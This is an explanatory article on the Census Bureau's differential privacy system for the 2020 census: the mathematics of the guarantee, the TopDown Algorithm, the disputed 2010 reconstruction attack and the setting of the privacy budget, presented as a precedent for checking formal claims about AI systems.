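# What the Census Bureau's Differential Privacy Dispute Shows About Verifying Formal Guarantees in AI Systems

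## What did the Census Bureau guarantee, and how did its system work?

The Census Bureau, an agency of the Commerce Department, counts the residents of the United States every ten years and publishes the results in tables that go down to the census block, an area with a few dozen residents on average. For the 2020 census, the Bureau protected these tables with differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to statistics that comes with a theorem about how much the published figures can reveal about any one person. Such a theorem is a formal guarantee, meaning a protection stated mathematically, with parameters and assumptions. People disputed the threat it addressed, how strong the protection was, whether the software matched the proof, and how much accuracy was lost to the noise, but few contested the mathematics. In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the method. Developers of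 AI models now make formal claims of this kind about their own systems, so the census dispute is a precedent for anyone who has to check those claims.

The Bureau has two conflicting duties, to publish usable counts and to keep respondents' answers confidential. *Noisy Measurements Are Important* (Abowd, 2024) lists three uses of the counts that have a direct basis in the Constitution or federal statute: apportioning the seats of the House of Representatives, redrawing the districts of every legislature in the country, and supporting the Bureau's own population estimates. Census data also guide the distribution of at least $675 billion in federal money a year (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022, *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*). *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) interprets Section 9 of Title 13 of the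 US Code as requiring the Bureau to prevent anyone from matching a respondent's identity and answers to a particular data release.

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied largely on swapping to meet that second duty. It exchanged some households' records with those of households elsewhere, so that a reader who thought they recognised a neighbour in a small table could not be sure. The Bureau had to keep the swap rate and the choice of households secret, because publishing them would have weakened the protection. Users therefore could not correct their analyses for the distortion, and outsiders could not look for bugs. Garfinkel and colleagues write that even inside the agency, only a small group of specialists knew the details and everyone else treated the process as a black box. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues,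 2022) describes errors of up to 15 per cent in published statistics on men and women over 65, which outside researchers traced to faults in the disclosure protection of the time.

In 2017 the Bureau decided that its older methods would not protect the 2020 census from known attacks, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). Its main concern was reconstruction, in which an attacker uses many published tables to infer the individual records behind them.

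### The definition

Suppose a table gives the number of 52-year-old women in a town as 523, and that without one of them, Jessie, it would read 522. How much the table reveals about Jessie depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who knows the ages of all the other women learns Jessie's age exactly, while someone who knows nothing about the town learns almost nothing. Kifer and colleagues, who give this example, point out that experts have never agreed on how much knowledge to assume. Differential privacy avoids this problem by making the output random. The table might read 523 with or without Jessie's answers, so the only thing left to measure is how much likelier 523 is in one case than in the other.

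Let M be the randomised procedure that turns confidential data into published output, and let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ in one unit. Such databases are neighbours. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₂) ∈ S).

The probabilities in this inequality come only from the noise in M. The data are fixed, and the inequality does not involve the attacker's beliefs. It also holds with D₁ and D₂ swapped, because it applies to every pair of neighbours in either order.

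The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value is a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution whatever Jessie or anyone else answered, so everyone is completely protected but the table is useless. At ε = 1 no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one database as under its neighbour. One simple procedure that meets this limit exactly reports a yes-or-no fact about Jessie truthfully with probability e/(1 + e), about 73 per cent, and falsely otherwise. If an attacker knows every record except Jessie's and gives some guess about hers a 20 per cent chance of being right, seeing the output of an ε = 1 procedure can raise that chance to about 40 per cent at most.

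The definition of "one unit" matters as much as ε. In the 2020 census, the unit was one person's record in the population tables and one housing unit's record in the housing tables. Neighbouring datasets can be defined as differing by the addition or removal of a record, or by a change to one record's contents. The Bureau used the second definition. It had already published the exact national total, 331,449,281, in April 2021, so the number of records was no longer secret. The guarantee therefore covers the contents of Jessie's record but not its existence. It also covers only one person at a time. If a family of five share an ethnicity and an address, an attacker may want to learn about all five records together. Applying the inequality five times gives a bound of e^(5ε), which is much weaker.

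The guarantee is relative to a world in which the Bureau had overwritten Jessie's record before computing anything. Whatever an attacker could learn in that world does not count as a breach. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and established the link between smoking and cancer. An insurer can use that result against a smoker born years after the study ended, but the study held no data on that person to leak. Similarly, if nearly everyone on a block belongs to one ethnic group, a stranger can guess the ethnicity of any resident, including one whose form the Bureau threw away. Differential privacy deliberately allows such inferences, because preventing them would mean not publishing statistics.

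### δ, ρ and the accounting

The Bureau wanted bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, and no finite ε covers Gaussian noise. Far out in the tails one database can make an output thousands of times likelier than its neighbour does, even though that output almost never occurs. The usual remedy is a small additive allowance, δ (delta):

P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₂) ∈ S) + δ.

δ caps the probability of an output that is possible under one database and impossible under the other, which would tell an attacker which database was used. People often read δ as the probability that the ε limit fails, but Kifer and colleagues show that this is wrong in general. δ has to be tiny because a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. For the US population, 1/n is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the Bureau quoted its figures at a smaller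 δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The Gaussian procedure never produces an output that is possible under only one of the two databases, so for the census δ is mostly an artefact of stating the guarantee in terms of ε and δ.

A better description of Gaussian noise looks at the whole range of outcomes. For a given output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under D₁ and D₂. Pure ε-differential privacy puts a hard ceiling of ε on this number. If the noise has variance σ² and one person can change the count by 1, the privacy loss has a bell curve of its own, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². It is usually moderate and occasionally large. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, is the variant that fits this shape. It requires

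D_λ(M(D₁) ‖ M(D₂)) ≤ ρ · λ for every λ > 1,

where D_λ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that puts more weight on the most revealing outputs as λ grows. The parameter ρ (rho) plays the part of the budget, and the Gaussian noise just described satisfies the condition with ρ = 1/(2σ²). One value of ρ corresponds to an endless curve of (ε, δ) pairs, so there is no single ε behind the census until somebody picks a δ. The widely quoted ε of 19.61 comes from this kind of translation.

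Two properties make differential privacy workable for an agency that publishes billions of numbers. The first is composition, which means that when several procedures run on the same data, their ε values add up to a limit on the combined loss, and so do their ρ values. Suppose a procedure reports the yes-or-no fact about Jessie twice, with fresh randomness at ε = 1 each time. The combined limit is ε = 2, yet about 39 per cent of the time the two reports contradict each other and an attacker learns nothing. The sum is a worst case, which is partly why the Bureau preferred to track ρ. Older methods have no comparable rule for adding up losses. Two releases that each look safe can expose a record when someone combines them, just as three equations together can determine three unknowns that none of them determines alone.

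The other property is immunity to post-processing. A computation that starts from the noisy output and never goes back to the confidential data cannot increase the privacy loss. This applies both to the Bureau's own adjustments to the tables and to an attacker with a data centre and a commercial database. This property is also why the Bureau could publish its source code and parameters, keeping only the random numbers secret.

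### The same guarantee as a limit on an attacker

A ratio of probabilities is hard to picture, and statisticians have a more concrete way of reading it. Imagine an attacker who knows every other record in the database and the full workings of M. The attacker looks at the output and has to decide between two versions of Jessie's record, D₁ and D₂. Call "it is D₂" an alarm. The false positive rate α is the chance of an alarm when the truth is D₁, and the power is the chance of an alarm when the truth is D₂. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, write the limit that ε-differential privacy puts on any such test as

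power ≤ the smaller of e^ε · α and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − α).

Both terms follow from the definition. If S is the set of outputs that trigger an alarm, the inequality caps the power at e^ε · α. If S is instead the set of outputs that trigger no alarm, its probability is 1 − α under D₁ and 1 − power under D₂, so 1 − α ≤ e^ε · (1 − power), which rearranges into the second term.

With ε = 1 and α = 0.05 the two terms come to 0.136 and 0.651, so the ceiling is 0.136. An attacker who had never seen the data, and who raised alarms at random 5 per cent of the time, would be right in 5 per cent of the cases where D₂ is the truth. With the data the attacker gets to 13.6 per cent at best. How fast the ceiling rises with ε is worth seeing:

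| ε | Highest possible power at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.983 |

Somewhere between an ε of 2 and 4, the guarantee goes from a real obstacle to almost none in the worst case. The ceiling has to hold for every procedure with that ε, including one that uses its whole privacy budget to expose Jessie. An attacker may do much worse than the ceiling allows against a procedure that spreads the budget over millions of unrelated counts. Kifer and colleagues make this argument for the census, and it is fair, but it depends on the details of the procedure as well as on ε.

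### The TopDown Algorithm

The Bureau uses the TopDown Algorithm to turn confidential records into protected ones. The algorithm takes the Census Edited File, the final confidential list of people and housing units after corrections, and produces a second list of the same form. The Bureau's ordinary tabulation software then makes tables from the second list. The Bureau released the first product made this way, the redistricting tables, on 12 August 2021.

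For these tables, the algorithm keeps five facts about each person: the block, one of 8 types of living arrangement (such as a household, a prison or student housing), whether the person is of voting age, whether the person is Hispanic, and one of 63 combinations of races. Without the block, there are 8 × 2 × 2 × 63 = 2,016 possible combinations of these facts. With 5,892,698 blocks that might have residents, the full table has almost 11.9 billion cells, more than thirty for every resident of the country. Nearly all of them are zero, which causes problems later.

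If the Bureau added noise only to the block counts and summed the results, the errors would add up in the totals for larger areas. Abowd and colleagues work through the arithmetic for total population with a budget of ρ = 1/2. Using the whole budget on blocks gives each block count a noise variance of only 1, but the national total has a variance of 5,892,698, or a typical error of about 2,400 people. Dividing the budget equally among six levels (nation, state, county, tract, block group and block) and measuring each level directly gives every count a variance of 6, which makes counts for large areas far more accurate and block counts somewhat less so.

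The actual system follows this second plan but splits the budget unequally. At each level, it runs up to eleven groups of queries about people, ranging from the total population to counts by race or voting age to the "detailed query" with all 2,016 cells. The total budget for the redistricting data was ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for people and 0.07 for housing units. Privacy losses add up across the six levels because each person appears once at every level, but not across blocks because each person is counted in only one.

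From the shares one can work out the noise. Changing a record takes a person out of one cell and puts them into another, so two counts move by 1, and a group of questions with noise variance σ² costs ρ = 1/σ². If a level receives a share c of the budget and a group of questions receives a share d of that level's portion, then σ² = 1/(ρ · c · d). For county totals this is 1/(2.56 × 0.109 × 0.763), about 4.7, which is a standard deviation of 2.2 people. The settings that Abowd and colleagues publish for the person tables give these figures:

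| Level | Share of the person budget | Noise on the total population (standard deviation) | Noise on each detailed cell (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | none, published exactly | 4.4 |
| State | 35.1% | 1.1, for tribal areas and the rest of a state separately | 4.5 |
| County | 10.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Block | 4.0% | 89 | 3.2 |

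About 60 per cent of the person budget went to plain population totals and about 21 per cent to the detailed query. Abowd, who sat on the committee that set the policy, later wrote that the detailed query got "the lion's share", which does not match the published settings. It did receive roughly sixteen times as much as the 252-cell table of race, ethnicity and voting age that redistricting depends on. A noisy block total has a standard deviation of 89, which makes it close to worthless by itself. The final estimate for a block therefore has to come mostly from its detailed cells, the totals for the larger areas that contain it, and the rule that counts cannot be negative. In a trial version from April 2021, blocks had received about half of the person budget. The Bureau chose to shift budget from blocks to larger areas, which made it harder to work out where a given person lives.

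The system draws its noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve on the integers in which the value x has a probability proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²). Earlier versions used a distribution with fatter tails, which the developers replaced after testing accuracy at comparable privacy budgets. They estimated that the whole 2020 census would need about 90 terabytes of random data.

At this point the system holds the noisy measurements, and the theorem already applies to them. They are not yet tables that the Bureau can print. Some counts are negative, and the tracts of a county do not add up to the county. The tabulation software also accepts only lists of whole people. So the estimation phase begins, and it runs from the top down, which explains the name:

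1. For the nation, the system finds the set of non-negative counts that lies closest to the noisy answers. "Closest" means the least sum of squared differences, with more weight on the answers that carry less noise.
2. A second optimisation rounds these counts to whole numbers without breaking any of the constraints.
3. The system freezes the national result and repeats both steps for the states, with the added rule that the states must sum to the nation. It then does the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks.

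In an invented example, the system has already fixed a block group's total at 13 people, and its three blocks have equally noisy counts of −3, 5 and 12. These sum to 14, and one is negative, so the optimisation replaces them with the closest non-negative counts that sum to 13, which are 0, 3 and 10. The negative count rises by 3, and the other two each fall by 2. Repeated over millions of blocks with many empty cells, such adjustments push small counts up and large counts down on average. This bias later became a main complaint about the data.

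At most levels, the developers had the system set total populations in a first pass and fill in the detail in a second, because the thousands of near-empty cells distorted the totals when it did both at once. They also regrouped blocks into custom block groups that follow town borders more closely, and they made the American Indian and Alaska Native areas of a state a separate branch of the tree, since the borders of these areas often cut across counties.

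Much of this machinery exists because the system has to output a list of people. A list needs a value for every combination of attributes, even those no table shows. Abowd counts about 1.5 billion independent statistics in the published redistricting tables and about 16 billion in the noisy measurements behind them.

### What the Bureau published exactly

The Bureau added no noise to a few figures, which it calls invariants. The only invariants in the redistricting data were the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico; the number of housing units in each block; and the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block, such as prisons, nursing homes, barracks and student residences. Below the state level, the Bureau did add noise to the number of people living in group quarters.

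In the Bureau's 2018 rehearsal for the census, Garfinkel and colleagues report, the exact population of every block was also an invariant. By 2020 the Bureau allowed invariants only for constitutional or operational reasons. State totals qualified on constitutional grounds, because they decide how many House seats each state gets. Only the allocation of seats strictly had to be correct, but the Bureau's policy committee judged that exact state totals were the most transparent way to ensure it. The building counts had an operational reason, because local governments help the Bureau keep its address list up to date, and the Bureau already gives out the number of addresses in each block for that purpose.

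Mathematically, making a figure invariant amounts to giving it an infinite ε. In a neighbouring database where Jessie lives in Ohio instead of Texas, two state totals are different. The Bureau publishes both totals exactly, so an attacker who knew every other resident's state could work out Jessie's with certainty. No such attacker exists, but Jessie's state is hidden only by the large number of other residents. The Bureau knowingly accepted this risk, which the theorem does not cover.

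The invariants also affect the guarantee for everything else in the tables. The immunity to post-processing holds only if later steps never return to the confidential data, but the TopDown Algorithm's optimisation uses invariants taken directly from the confidential file. Terada and colleagues show that if two neighbouring databases have identical invariants, the optimisation treats their noisy counts in the same way, so the limit on an attacker carries over to the released tables. For those tables, the theorem therefore covers a change to Jessie's race, age group or ethnicity, or a move from one house to another within the state, but not a move across a state line or a change that would leave a nursing home empty.

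*Census TopDown* (2022), a study by outside researchers of the effects on redistricting, calls the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood". The Bureau's own experts conceded in 2018 that differential privacy with invariants had no well-developed theory, and Abowd and colleagues state that their accounting ignores any contribution from the invariants. The gap in the guarantee looks narrow for the redistricting data, because the exact figures are either state totals or facts about buildings that are mostly visible from the street. It would have been much wider if the Bureau had also published exact block populations.

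### Five things to dispute

A person can accept the whole proof and still reject the Bureau's claim that it protected the census well. The claim has five parts, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The theorem bounds how much an attacker gains from one person's record. It cannot show whether real attackers had the means and motive to exploit the older tables, or whether anyone would have been harmed. Those are empirical questions that experiments can help answer.

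The Bureau's theorem covers one record at a time and assumes that the record exists. It doesn't rule out inferences that could be made without that record, and it excludes the invariants. There are defensible reasons for each of these limits, but someone told only that the census "satisfies differential privacy" will probably imagine a broader guarantee, such as that nobody can guess their ethnicity from the tables.

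The theorem holds for every value of ε, so it does not help in assessing the parameters. At ε = 10 and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the upper bound on an attacker's success is 0.99996, yet the procedure still satisfies the definition. An outsider therefore learns very little from the name of the method without also knowing ε, the δ that goes with it and the unit to which both apply.

The proof covers a procedure on paper, so someone must separately check that the software draws its noise from the right distribution and adds up its budget correctly. The program that ran in June 2021 had 461 Python files with more than 78,000 lines, built on a general framework and a commercial optimiser. Terada and colleagues found through a line-by-line comparison that the public code converts ρ into ε with a different formula from the one named in the Bureau's own paper. This mismatch affects how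 the Bureau reported the guarantee but does not change the noise. Bureau staff also compared the output with the confidential file before release. Abowd and colleagues admit that this step does not strictly follow the rules of formal privacy, but add that the review flagged no errors.

Finally, the system introduces errors into the counts that mapmakers, demographers, small towns and tribes use. A privacy theorem does not limit the size of these errors. The noise is easy to describe because the Bureau published its distribution. The errors from the optimisation are harder to describe because they depend on the confidential data and follow no simple formula. Abowd and colleagues call them the hardest part of the system to control.

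## Was there a real attack to guard against?

The Bureau gave up swapping because its own researchers had attacked the published 2010 tables between 2016 and 2019 and believed they had succeeded. Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, told a federal court in *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021) that the results were "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". Several outside researchers replied that most of the attack's success was luck.

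### Solving a block by hand

A published table puts conditions on the records behind it. If four women have a mean age of 33.5, their ages sum to 134, and any list of residents that breaks this rule is wrong. Database reconstruction means collecting so many conditions that only one list, or a few similar ones, can satisfy them all. The Census Bureau used this example of a seven-person block in a 2020 presentation:

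| Group | Mean age | Median age | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 38 | 30 | 7 |
| Married | 54 | 51 | 4 |
| White | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Black | 48.5 | 51 | 4 |
| Black women and girls | 36.7 | 36 | 3 |
| Women and girls | 33.5 | 30 | 4 |
| Men | 44 | 30 | 3 |

Multiplying each group's count by its mean age gives the sum of its ages. The sum is 194 for the four Black residents and 110 for the three Black women and girls, so the one Black man is 84. The median age of the women and girls is 36, so one of them is 36 and the other two ages add up to 74. The median age of all four Black residents is 51, which is halfway between the two middle ages. One of these is 36, so the other is 66, and the youngest resident is 8.

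The one White woman is 134 − 110 = 24 years old. The three men's ages total 132, which leaves 48 for the two White men. The men's median age is 30, so the two White men are 30 and 18. The four married people's ages total 216, so they must be the residents aged 30, 36, 66 and 84, the only four ages on the list with that sum. We now know the age, sex, race and marital status of all seven residents. The Bureau wrote the same problem as 164 equations, and a 2013 laptop solved them in 0.2 seconds.

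Publishing only totals for larger groups does not reliably prevent this. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post co-signed by other researchers in the field, describes a hypothetical county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company, where an agency publishes only combined workforce totals. Adding the total for the two breweries to the total for the two publicly owned firms (the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler), then subtracting the total for South Bend, gives exactly twice the workforce of the North Bend brewery.

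The census tables mostly contain counts, which are easier to work with than medians. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, reconstruct the records of a real block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama. One table shows a single man aged 67 to 69. The same table for White residents also shows one, and another table shows no Hispanic residents, so he is White and not Hispanic, on a block where 12 of the 16 residents are Black. The other 15 records can be deduced in the same way, and no other list of records fits the tables. There are also many equations for the country as a whole. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, count at least 7.7 billion independent statistics in three sets of 2010 tables, about 25 for every resident.

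### The attack on the 2010 census

The Bureau's researchers took tables on age, sex, race and ethnicity for blocks and tracts, and used a commercial optimiser to find a list of people for every block that was consistent with those tables. The later paper uses 34 tables, which contain about 5 billion independent statistics for inhabited areas, out of more than 150 billion statistics that the Bureau published from that census.

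Such a list has no names. To attach them, the researchers used consumer databases that the Bureau had bought around 2010, which listed people's names, addresses, sex and dates of birth. If a reconstructed record matched a person in the database on block, sex and age, the simulated attacker assigned the record's race and ethnicity to that person. The Bureau calls this a putative reidentification. The researchers then looked the person up in the confidential census file and counted the reidentification as confirmed if everything matched. They also ran the attack with names, addresses, sex and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent data, such as another government agency.

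| Result | 2021 declarations | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records that match a real one, with exact age | 46.5% | 46.6% |
| The same, with approximate age | 71% (within one year) | 91.9% (same age group) |
| Putative reidentifications, commercial data | 138 million | 166 million |
| Confirmed, commercial data | 52 million (38% of putative) | 68 million (41%) |
| Putative reidentifications, census-quality data | 238 million | 268 million |
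| Confirmed, census-quality data | 179 million (75%) | 208.5 million (78%) |

The later paper reports larger numbers, probably mostly because it uses a looser rule for matching ages. In 2021 an age counted as correct if it was within a year. The later paper accepts any age in the correct one of 38 groups, which span five years for many adults. The share of exact matches hardly moved, so the larger numbers do not mean that the attack became much stronger.

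In both versions, the attacker starts with a name, address, sex and age. The attack adds only race and ethnicity.

### Better than guessing?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its match rate with what chance alone would produce. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. They then drew new combinations of age and sex, looked for each one on each block, and found a match 52.6 per cent of the time. Because American blocks are segregated, guessing that everyone belongs to the block's largest racial and ethnic group is right for 77.8 per cent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives a chance match rate of 40.9 per cent, not far below the Bureau's 46.5 per cent. They also found that the Bureau's match rate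 was three times as high on large blocks as on small ones. Chance would produce this pattern, because a large block is likely to contain someone of almost any description.

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) points out a flaw in the simulation. The simulation measures the chance that a random block contains at least one person of a given age and sex. If a block has a single 50-year-old woman and ten guesses describe a 50-year-old woman, all ten count as hits. The Bureau's procedure removes each person from the pool after one match, so nine of those guesses would fail. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the simulation got age and sex right only 2.6 per cent of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction matched on age, sex, race and ethnicity in just over 20 per cent of cases. Ruggles and Van Riper correctly note that guessing the exact year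 within a five-year age group would succeed about 20 per cent of the time, but this suggests that the reconstruction had nearly everything else right.

Their demand for a baseline was fair all the same, and the later paper meets it. Abowd and colleagues kept the block, sex and age group from the tables and replaced the reconstructed race and ethnicity with guesses. One method always guesses the most common combination on the block. Another draws at random in proportion to the block's population. The table gives the percentage of putative reidentifications that were right:

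| Source of race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, census-quality data | Most exposed people, census-quality data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.2 |
| Most common on the block | 45.9 | 76.6 | 2.5 |
| Random draw from the block | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.2 |

When the attacker has commercial data, always guessing the majority gives 76 million correct answers over the whole population, compared with 68 million for the reconstruction. The totals the Bureau presented in court, 52 million and 179 million people, are therefore poor measures of how much the tables revealed. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) also shows that majority guessing works at least as well on tables protected with differential privacy, so by the Bureau's headline measure, its new system would have failed too.

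### Learning about a population and learning about a person

The last column of the table strongly supports the Bureau's case. Abowd and colleagues use differential privacy's standard, under which an inference is not a breach if it would work without the person's record. Most correct guesses that someone belongs to their block's majority are not breaches by that standard.

The man in Alabama is different because, without his record, the tables would show no man aged 67 to 69 on his block, and the best guess from his neighbours would be that he is Black. Only his own answers make the correct inference possible. To measure this effect exactly, Abowd and colleagues would have had to remove one person's record, redo the swapping, the tables and the attack, and repeat this for many other people. They judged that they didn't have the computing power, so they studied the people for whom the difference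 should be largest.

Each of these "most exposed people" differs from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, is the only person there of their sex and age group, and lives on a block whose tables have a single solution. The reconstruction was right about 95 per cent of the time for this group. Guessing the majority fails for them almost by definition, so the random draw is the fairer comparison. It was right about 20 per cent of the time, and the gap is too large to be luck.

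The group is much smaller than the headline totals, though. The 3.4 million people mentioned in the paper's abstract are the whole group. With census-quality data, the attack gave an answer for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million. With the commercial data that someone could have bought in 2010, it was correct for 560,000, or roughly one US resident in 550. Even the 95 per cent overstates the success of an attacker with commercial data, because it covers only people whom the databases placed on the correct block. A buyer would not know who those people were, and only 37 per cent of the database entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. However, Abowd and colleagues also count a broader group of 23.8 million people who differ from the majority on blocks of fewer than 100 residents, and more than half of the attack's answers for this group were right.

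The researchers also tried the same attack on the 2010 data after protecting it with other methods. With the 2020 system, the attack's accuracy for the most exposed people fell to about 22 per cent, hardly better than a random draw. It was still 97 per cent after swapping 5 per cent of households and 78 per cent after swapping half of them, and swapping half made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. Desfontaines bases his defence of differential privacy on this kind of comparison in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, written just after the June 2026 ban. He argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data most useful among the options that stopped the attack.

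### Could an attacker tell a hit from a miss?

A correct guess is of limited use to an attacker who can't tell it from a wrong one. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each gives people different identities. The Bureau picked one and checked it against confidential data that no outsider has. He and the computer scientist Josep Domingo-Ferrer summed up their view in the title of a 2023 article, *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*.

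Abowd and colleagues answered the point about multiple solutions by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between two lists that both fit the tables. The share is zero for 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, so only one list fits the tables for each of those blocks. Over the whole country, the share is at most 20.1 per cent. Two of the tables directly give the sex and age group of every resident, so only race, ethnicity and exact year of age remain uncertain. An attacker can do this calculation with public data alone. An earlier version of the experiment left out two tables on race, and only 83 million people lived on blocks with a single solution. Adding those tables raised the number by 14 million, and the Bureau had published many other tables that the researchers never used.

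This refutes the claim that any reconstruction is as good as another, at least for those 97 million people. An attacker still cannot be certain about a person, because the Bureau made the tables from the file after swapping. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, where the Bureau did much of its swapping, only 74 per cent of the records in that file match the original census answers, so an attacker could recover a record perfectly and still be wrong about who lives there.

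The critics have better evidence for the remaining blocks. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) tests a related method, which produces many candidate lists and treats the records that appear most often as the most reliable. Almost none of the rare types of record in the candidate lists were equally rare in the real data, yet people with rare records are the ones a reidentification attack is supposed to expose. This problem does not arise on a block with a single solution, because a rare record on the list has to be in the swapped file.

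Abowd conceded in his declaration that an outsider would need to do extra work to learn how many matches were right, such as contacting a sample of the people named. But he argued that the attacker would know which blocks had more reliable matches. *Supplemental Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021) reports that with commercial data, 72 per cent of matches were right on blocks with fewer than ten residents, against 21 per cent on blocks with a thousand or more. Block populations were public, so an attacker could concentrate on small blocks. This would be enough for a marketing firm, for example, that wanted a long list that was mostly right. Someone with a single target would still face roughly a one in four chance of error, even on a small block.

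His other argument does not depend on confirmation. The Bureau's rules forbade it to release individual records for areas with fewer than 100,000 people, and the reconstruction yields individual records for single blocks. About 44 per cent of residents were the only person of their sex and exact age on their block. If the old rules for individual records were right, the Bureau should never have published such detailed tables. This is a good argument that the rules were inconsistent, but the inconsistency could also mean that the rules for individual records were too strict.

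### From possible to likely

Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that anyone would attempt this attack, since the census asks about age, sex, race, family relationships and home ownership, and much of that is available elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration. In their view, a larger attack could reveal whether a couple is of the same sex, whether a child is adopted or whether a household has more people than its lease allows. The experiment did not test for these more worrying disclosures.

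There is little evidence of real attacks. Desfontaines (2024), who then worked for a company that develops differential privacy software, concedes in *Five stages of accepting provably robust anonymization* that there are few if any known cases of criminals carrying them out. He cites a study by Os Keyes and Abraham Flaxman, who identified 605 transgender children by attacking simulated data protected with the 2010 methods. He also quotes a state demographer's remark that one could build a file of individual records from the old tables, though it was "a pain in the neck". He mentions a start-up that reconstructed census records to target health insurance advertising, but doesn't name it or cite a document that a reader could check. Attackers have good reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that attacks never happen.

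Better experiments could settle much of the technical dispute. Ruggles asks whether reconstructed records identify the right person more often than names drawn at random from the commercial database. The Bureau could test this because it holds both files. A blind trial would be more convincing. An outside team would get only the public tables and whatever data it could buy, and would have to name people, state what it had inferred about them and say how confident it was in each answer. The Bureau would then score the answers in private. If the team's confident answers were nearly all right for people unlike their neighbours, the objection about confirmation would fail. The trial should include family relationships, because disclosing them could do more damage. These experiments would not show how many people want to carry out such an attack. Finding that out would require investigating data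 brokers, political consultants and government agencies.

As Abowd stresses in his supplemental declaration, a successful attack in an experiment proves that the risk is high, but a failed one proves little, because somebody may later find a better method or better data. This is the main reason to want a theorem that covers every attacker, though such a theorem does not establish how many attackers there are.

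Consider a landlord who might use census tables to find out that a tenant has too many people in the flat. Whatever the landlord does with the tables is post-processing, so ε-differential privacy for household records would give

P(tenant is caught, with the real record) ≤ e^ε · P(tenant is caught, with a different record in its place).

At ε = 1, if the chance with the substitute record is 1 in 10 million, the chance with the real one is at most about 2.7 in 10 million. If it is 1 in 10, the limit is about 27 in 100. The inequality holds in both cases, and only evidence about landlords can show which is closer to the truth. The 2010 tables had no such limit, so nobody could rule out a large increase in the tenant's risk, but that does not show that the risk was large.

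## Who set the privacy budget, and what does 19.61 mean?

The landlord example used ε = 1, but the Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, and e^19.61 is about 328 million. If the landlord would catch the tenant 1 time in 10 million with a substitute record, the inequality caps the probability with the real record at about 33, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Critics could fairly ask what the theorem was still good for. That depends on the noise the Bureau actually added, which 19.61 describes poorly.

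### From 0.25 to 19.61

An internal Census Bureau committee, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, set the budget at every stage. In its first decision, on 8 November 2018, it chose ε = 0.25 for a census rehearsal in Providence, Rhode Island. According to the Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.13* (2019), the Bureau had committed to giving up privacy for accuracy only where a statute required it or the public clearly benefited. Nobody was going to draw districts from the Providence tables, so the committee could accept a lot of noise in them.

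From 2019 on, outsiders could see how a given budget affected the tables. The Bureau ran the new system on the 2010 census and published the results as demonstration data, which users could compare with the 2010 tables they already had. For the first set, in October 2019, the committee chose ε = 6.0. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) states that the goal was the lowest ε that would support users' legitimate needs.

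*Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, from the California Department of Finance, notes that users found significant distortions in small areas and in the figures on race and ethnicity. Figures for towns and county subdivisions were distinctly less accurate than those for counties, according to a presentation in the National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020), the proceedings of a workshop on this first release. Unlike counties, towns and subdivisions get no direct share of the privacy budget.

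The Bureau first tried to fix the algorithm without raising the privacy budget. In 2020 it released three more sets of demonstration data, all at ε = 4.5, so that users could see what each improvement did. According to the Census Bureau's *Latest Privacy-Protected Demonstration Data and Metrics* (2020), the committee was due to set the final budget in December 2020. The committee did not set it until June 2021.

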